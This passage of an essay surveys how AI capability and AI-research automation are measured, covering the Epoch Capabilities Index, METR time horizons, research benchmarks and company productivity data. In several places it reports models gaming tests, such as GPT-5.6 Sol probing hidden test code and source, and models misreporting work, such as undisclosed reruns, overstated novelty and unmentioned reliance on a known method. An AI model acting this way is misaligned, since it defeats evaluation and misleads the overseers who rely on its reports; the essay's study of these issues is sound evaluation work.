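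Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks, not skill at particular ones. A single value means little without others to compare it with. The original paper found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on its scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index's scale, but, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects, the intervals are equal only because of the modelling assumptions.

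The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, that benchmark would count about twice as much, even though the questions and the models' answers were the same. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. It has no comparable remedy for models trained to do well on particular benchmarks, and acknowledges that the index may overestimate their capabilities.

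### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues wanted a measure that people could interpret without knowing anything about benchmarks. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

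To find each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

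The model attempts each task several times, currently six, with tools for running commands and editing files. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t))).

Here *t* is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but it uses the time humans take as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the models' results.

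Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 77 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 23 percent chance on a 16-hour task. It crosses 80 percent at 48 minutes, which is the model's 80 percent horizon. Real models have similar gaps between the two horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's first result for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Kwa and colleagues did not report horizons at 95 percent or above, because that would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

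The 50 percent time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a model does not have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

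METR uses times from people who are new to the task. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would have predicted. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced team member.

### Recent values and their intervals

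In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
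| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

METR corrected a calculation error that March, so its later figures differ somewhat. *Time Horizon 1.1* also shows how much the choice of tasks affects the results. When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

The intervals come from repeating the calculation thousands of times with randomly redrawn tasks and attempts. They are wide, but they overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better, because if the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, the estimates for both models rise. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

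Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

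### When models outrun the tasks

METR can still calculate a horizon for a model that succeeds at most of the longest tasks, but only by extending the curve beyond the data. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model solves 16 of 20. With an assumed steepness (β) of 0.6, the curve falls to 50 percent at about 40 hours, which is the model's horizon. Two more successes would raise the horizon to about 101 hours. With 16 successes and β at 0.8, it would be 27 hours.

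Adding more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the others. Timing a person on a week-long task takes at least a week, and some of the people who try it will fail. The human times are therefore least reliable for the longest tasks, which are the ones needed to measure the best current models.

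Sparse data can distort the curve even when the tasks are still hard enough to test the model. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. Its failure on every task of two to four hours lowered the whole curve. The post objects to people drawing conclusions about the future of AI from 14 samples.

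In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results without assuming that the human times were exact. This widened the uncertainty intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since a task is harder than it looks if only the fastest or luckiest people finish it. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This supports the trend, unless METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. METR (2026) also found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6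 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests.

Human time may also not be a good stand-in for difficulty. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this by estimating the relationship from data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The revised curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard ones.

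*BRIDGE* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It estimated difficulty purely from models' results on several benchmarks, found that difficulty rose in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and reproduced METR's exponential trend. This partly agrees with Nguyen and Fithian, who also found a nearly straight line outside the flat stretch. The flat stretch matters more for interpreting progress in 2023 and 2024 than for interpreting models with horizons of many hours. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks, for which there are few human times to compare with.

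### Whether one number is enough

The ECI rests on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. How useful the index is depends on how much the single number leaves out.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, so a single score can capture much of the difference between them. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores.

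The index also agrees fairly well with the time horizon. Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of the models METR had measured to fit a formula that converts index scores into horizons, and kept the rest to check it. The relationship accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, which is between METR's earlier and later estimates. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

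Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to see what else is in the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well at everything from graduate-level science questions to programming.

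The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than what random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at using a computer for office tasks but bad at understanding videos and solving very hard mathematics problems. A colleague of the author looked at its weights and said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's. The remaining components looked like noise.

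Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in the errors of their index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench, the programming benchmark, than its overall capability would predict. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the analysis filled in the missing scores from the models with the most similar results, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. Comparing models from different years has a similar effect. Suppose two abilities are unrelated, but separate teams at every company improve both a little each year. Models from 2022 will be bad at both and models from 2026 good at both, so the scores will be highly correlated overall, even if they are uncorrelated among models released in the same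 month. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering many years have higher correlations for this reason.

### Where the common factor comes from

A large first component is compatible with two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model's results on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and AI companies pay to improve each ability.

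The selection of benchmarks could produce the same pattern. Epoch AI prefers widely used and economically valuable benchmarks, which are also the ones developers have most reason to improve on. An ability that no company cares about is unlikely to have a popular benchmark, so models could lack that ability without it showing up as a low correlation.

There is evidence for each explanation. Developers once trained language models only to predict text from the web, and the models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks without being trained for each one. That is hard to explain if every ability is separate. But Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that training on one kind of task improves others only to a limited extent. Companies also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries,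 which would make little sense if general improvement were enough. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation but calls its evidence weak. A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual task that was absent from the training data, but outsiders do not know what that data contains.

The ECI can be defended as a summary of scores, because it summarises them equally well whatever causes the common factor. If companies continue to work on everything at once, the scores will continue to rise together. But the cause matters when the ECI is used to infer abilities that no benchmark covers. A model that gains 10 points has probably also become better at choosing research questions if the deep explanation is right, but it may not have improved at that at all if the contingent one is right.

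### What neither measure includes

Both measures depend on tasks that people can specify in advance and score afterwards. METR scored the tasks in its original suite automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated many of their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, such as driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends in these domains but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

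The November 2026 update included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the tests and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores.

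Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80 percent success, time horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios combine the difference between tidy and messy work with the errors of a conversion formula that nobody has tested far beyond the models it was fitted to, so they do not show that either measure is inaccurate for its own tasks. But they are a strong reason not to treat a horizon on METR's tasks as the length of job that a company can hand over to a model.

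Neither measure accounts for a model's price or speed, so two models with the same scores get the same rating even if one costs a hundred times as much to run. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the cheaper model. Running cost was also the more likely bottleneck in Tadepalli's model of the feedback loop.

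METR designs its tasks to need no background knowledge so that they are fair to both people and models. Each of a model's attempts is independent of the others, so the score would not reflect a system's ability to learn from its first attempt and do better on its sixth. Most benchmarks in the ECI work the same way. Yet much of an experienced researcher's value comes from knowledge picked up over months on one project, including which ideas have already failed.

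Neither score separately measures the ability to improve other AI systems. Some of METR's tasks are machine-learning research, and Epoch AI publishes versions of its index for software engineering and mathematics alone, which are closer to the work of building AI than the overall index. But all of these measure how well a model completes the task it is given. In the experiments with hyperagents, by contrast, researchers scored a program by how good its successors were. To get a comparable figure for a language model, a laboratory would have to let the model work on its successor and then test the successor.

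## Tests of how well AI does AI research

Testing whether a model can build its successor would cost about as much as training a leading model, so researchers test AI on smaller pieces of AI research. Agents do well when the task is to improve a number that a computer can check. Their work has so far been much weaker when they have to decide what to investigate and what would count as an answer.

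### Benchmarks made from research tasks

OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. An agent trains a model on the data and submits predictions, and a program compares them with the human leaderboard. When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, the best agent did well enough for a medal in 16.9 percent of the competitions. By February 2026, an agent using Gemini 3 had reached 64.4 percent, according to *AI R&D Automation*.

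METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, is closer to the work of an AI company. It has seven problems, such as making GPU code run faster. Agents and human experts start each problem with a working solution and try to improve it. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

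PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. A language model grades each attempt against a long checklist that the papers' authors helped to write. The best agent in the first round of tests earned 21 percent of the credit. On a few of the papers, human researchers were behind an agent at first but overtook it after about a day. Reproducing results is much easier with the original code and data. CORE-Bench supplies both, and the best score on it rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025.

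In July 2026, METR (2026) still described agents as ahead of people on small budgets and behind them on large ones. The same agent can therefore score above or below a human expert, depending on the budget used in the test.

### What the same money buys

As a solution, METR proposes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would produce the same improvement. Suppose people can speed up a program by 1 percent for every $1,000. An agent speeds it up by 2 percent after spending $500 and by a total of 3 percent after spending $3,000, then makes no further gains. At $500 the agent is ahead, since people would have achieved only 0.5 percent. At $3,000 both reach 3 percent, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

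Stopping the agent at $500 and starting it again does not gain another 2 percent each time. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the low apples but cannot reach the high ones, and on a second run the low apples are already gone.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors told METR they had spent about 140 hours on six changes that together saved 9.8 percent. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other changes and estimated that each 1 percent saved took roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

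Six models then worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary at random, so METR ran at least 40 more trials of every solution that a model reported as an improvement. The gains reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speedup of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 percent.

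The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what people's work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate relies largely on two people's memories, so I would trust the measured speedups more than the dollar figures. The human and agent costs are also not quite comparable. GPU time made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, but METR left it out of the human costs because the contributors had spent little on it. A more economical set-up would have lowered the agents' costs, though METR doubts it would have changed the horizons much.

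The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The maintainer most liked its work on measuring where training was losing time and rewriting the data-loading code.

A 1.5 percent gain would add little to a feedback loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the speedup from Opus 4.8 carried over to the largest models, which nobody has tested, it would add about a tenth of a point. A laboratory would need about 74 such gains to triple efficiency, and the agent had trouble finding more after the first. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are now several releases old, and the starting program already included some improvements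 made by AI.

If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the horizon will be undefined. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

### Inventing a training method

Speeding up an existing program does not require a new idea about how to train models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test whether models can invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes.

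Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no access to the internet. The model had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch AI scored the result as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15 percent.

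On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from steps outside the task. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When they made little progress, both models repeated almost identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. If a method's true average score is 50 and its score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5 even though the method hasn't improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but its write-up mentioned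 them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also presented ideas as new contributions when they had little effect or came from existing work. Anyone relying on such reports would have to check every result, which takes up some of the research time that automation is supposed to save.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released new models that had probably learned about SDPO in training, so the task now tested whether these models could implement a known idea rather than invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code for the method's name but never mentioned SDPO in its account of its work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave the text of the paper to the older Fable 5. None of these models matched the original result, so implementing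 the idea was also difficult.

The study compares the models with a single human success. Researchers publish the methods that work, and a typical researcher with the same task and 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed, so the result does not mean that Sol is 15 percent as good as a human researcher. It is better evidence that, at the time, a company could not reliably get an advance of this size by giving one of these models a week's worth of research to do alone.

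### Research questions without an answer key

Epoch AI could measure progress by the trained model's performance, but many research questions have no such measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not have memorised or looked up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

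One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it started with. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, GPUs for experiments and full access to the web. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

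The agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

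But the original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The problems began when early experiments failed. The agent working on tables tried six approaches on small or artificial tests and dropped them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

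The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up had held the model back. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small experiments, and made no new contribution either.

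Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. I doubt that bias explains the rejections, because the AI reviewers found similar faults and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. A more serious limitation is that the agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

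Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues argue that models fail to learn from their mistakes, citing a board game at which Opus 4.8 and others did not improve over 30 attempts. But Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 now improve substantially over ten games. Doing research alone is still hard for current systems. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges in which agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and ways of measuring success. All five models tested fell below the target.

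### Where projects go wrong

In an earlier study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) divided the research process among six agents and made four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents defaulted to familiar choices from their training data, departed from the plan when the work got difficult, and lost track of earlier steps on long tasks. They also lacked knowledge of the subject, designed weak experiments and reported success despite obvious failures.

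The agents in the shadow evaluations made nearly the opposite of that last mistake, abandoning promising claims after weak tests. The models and instructions differed, but in both cases the agents misjudged what their evidence supported.

Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted Trehan and Chopra's fourth paper. An acceptance like this is weak evidence of an agent's reliability. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The results suggested that repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one acceptance. Trehan and Chopra avoid this problem by reporting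 all four attempts.

### Which kind of research the loop needs

Part of the gap between optimisation and open-ended research comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Such a choice may take months to prove worthwhile, whereas a computer can mark thousands of programming exercises in a day.

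Automatic checking also helps the model while it works on the task. GPT-5.5 could time its 650 programs, so it did not need good judgement to tell which was fastest. It had no similar way to check whether a question was worth asking.

A company might eventually use AI reviews of papers as a score for training. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers consistently gave the agents' two papers poor marks, apart from one lenient tool. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable, and these two cases don't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good paper.

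In Cunningham and colleagues' model, any improvement in algorithmic efficiency contributes to the feedback loop, however an agent finds it, so open-ended research is not itself required. Programming is already a large part of AI development, and Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI can now automate it well enough to speed up everyone who builds AI systems. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research.

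The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that optimisation can produce large gains but relies on ideas from elsewhere. METR estimates that changes borrowed from existing research took about two hours of work for each 1 percent gain, while original ones took about eight times as long. Much of the fast early progress came from borrowing. The contest has also produced new ideas, such as Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that developers now use widely, but people, not AI systems, invented it. Agents that could only optimise might speed up AI research for a while, then slow down as they ran out of ideas to borrow. Recursive self-improvement would probably need people or AI systems to supply new ideas for it to continue.

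### When a score becomes the target

A score can also rise because someone is trying to raise it. This problem, known as Goodhart's law, affects any measure used as a target. Developers can train a model on tasks like a benchmark's, and the model may find a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

METR (2026) had this problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it discarded them, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

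Held-out tests make this harder because they use tasks or data that were unavailable while the developer and the model were choosing what to submit. The shadow evaluations, for example, used unpublished papers. METR applied the same idea to random variation in the speedrun by adding 40 runs, from which the agents could not select a lucky result because the runs had not happened yet. After agents tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task, METR also kept the timer and the final check in files that the agents could not edit.

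Held-out tests stop working once their contents become known. METR first started the speedrun from a record set in 2024, but Claude Opus 4.7 had memorised later records and copied them, so METR switched to a more recent record. SDPO became unsuitable as a test of invention during a single study. Researchers can replace old questions with new unpublished ones, but experts must write and grade each one. Keeping tasks secret also cannot fix a benchmark that measures the wrong skill. For example, a secret set of optimisation problems would still be a poor test of whether a model can choose a research question.

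### One round and many

If a future model matches SDPO without having seen it, that would be strong evidence that AI can do one round of research alone. But the next round might be easier or harder. The new method might not work on the largest models, or might not make the next model any better at research.

Burtsev argues that RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench increasingly measure parts of the self-improvement loop, but do not show how better research ability affects the productivity of later AI development. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the effects through several generations of models. They would need to know how much of each improvement survives testing and training to reach the next model, and how quickly further progress gets harder.

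A direct test of recursive self-improvement would start with model A improving a training method. Researchers would use the improved method to train model B, then give A and B equal budgets to improve the method further from the same point. If B improved it more than A did, the first round would have produced a better improver. Repeating this with models C and D would show whether the advantage grew or shrank. This test would apply to whole models the comparison with a frozen improver used in the experiments on self-editing programs.

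The test is difficult to run because any model large enough to do research is very expensive to retrain. Limiting the test to post-training, the shorter phase after a model has learned to predict text, would reduce the cost. Agents can already do some of this work. *AI R&D Automation* reports that in early 2026 the best agents achieved improvements of 25 to 28 percent on PostTrainBench, where they post-train small models, compared with 51 percent for human developers. But researchers would still need to post-train a model capable of doing the next round itself.

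Failing a single-round test does not rule out a feedback loop either, because all these tests have agents work mostly alone. In a company, people can choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed, while AI does the engineering. METR points out that its expenditure horizon does not measure this combination, which could achieve more than people or agents alone.

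## Records and surveys from AI companies

Company records cover the joint work of people and AI, which tests of a model working alone leave out. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much code their staff produce, how much computing their AI agents use and how much researchers think AI helps them. Nearly all of these figures have risen steeply, but none directly measures how much research gets done. The most detailed attempt to estimate research output from one of them suggests that by mid-2026 AI had enabled an Anthropic researcher to get two to three times as much done, though some of its author's colleagues dispute its assumptions.

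### Code and computing

Anthropic counts the lines of code that its engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. The number per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and was about eight times as high by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and as 2021 to 2025 in another, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

The bigger problem is that lines of code measure only quantity. A model may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and staff may ask it for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

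The share of merged code that Claude wrote, more than 80 percent in May 2026, is an even weaker measure of productivity. The share is the same whether a team merges 100 lines a day and Claude writes 80 of them, or merges 800 and Claude writes 640. The figure probably understates Claude's authorship, because Anthropic cannot trace every line and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically.

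The main figure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the announcement of that model, is a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models internally. The announcement also reports that OpenAI's agents processed about 22 times as much text as before. OpenAI did not publish the share itself. It must have started at 1 percent or less, since a share cannot exceed 100 percent. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent, which would hardly have changed how OpenAI uses its chips, or from 0.5 to 50 percent, which would have changed it greatly. OpenAI adds that usage figures do not by themselves measure research progress. In its safety report on the same models, OpenAI judged that none reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

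### From code to research

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift. An uplift of two means that AI helps as much as if researchers did everything twice as fast. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

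In the simplest version, uplift is

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half. Each doubling of code then raises research output by about 41 percent, and three doublings raise it 2.83-fold.

This version sets σ, here the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, to one. When σ is lower, extra code is worth less without more planning, thinking and writing. Kwa tried a range of values for σ, and the answer barely changed.

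| σ | Implied speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours of an eight-hour day coding. If σ is 0.5, the researcher now codes 23 times as fast and spends only 1.4 hours coding, which produces eight times as much code and leaves 6.6 hours for other work. If σ is 2, the researcher codes only 4.8 times as fast but spends 6.6 hours coding, which also produces eight times as much code. That leaves only 1.4 hours for other work, but the extra code makes up for much of the loss. The overall gain is a little under threefold in both cases.

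The close agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that small changes in σ around one have no effect when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is near Anthropic's figure. Kwa also uses the table to rule out values of σ below about 0.5, since it is implausible that researchers spend only 3.5 percent of their time coding. If coding and other work were perfect complements, code output could not have tripled. Anthropic could narrow the range further by publishing how its staff divide their time.

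The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. The same formula would give an uplift of 1.9 if researchers had spent 30 percent of their time on coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70 percent. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary β.

AI also probably speeds up writing throwaway scripts more than writing code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa modelled the two kinds of code separately, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

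### How much of the code counts

Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Most of the disagreement is about whether the new code is as valuable as the old.

Some of the increase may come from AI writing more verbose code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, for which the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, so the later rise to eight times cannot come mainly from AI replacing humans who write more concise code.

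Other code may be concise but barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. One of them, Nate Rush, objected that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also thinks no single metric can settle the matter this early.

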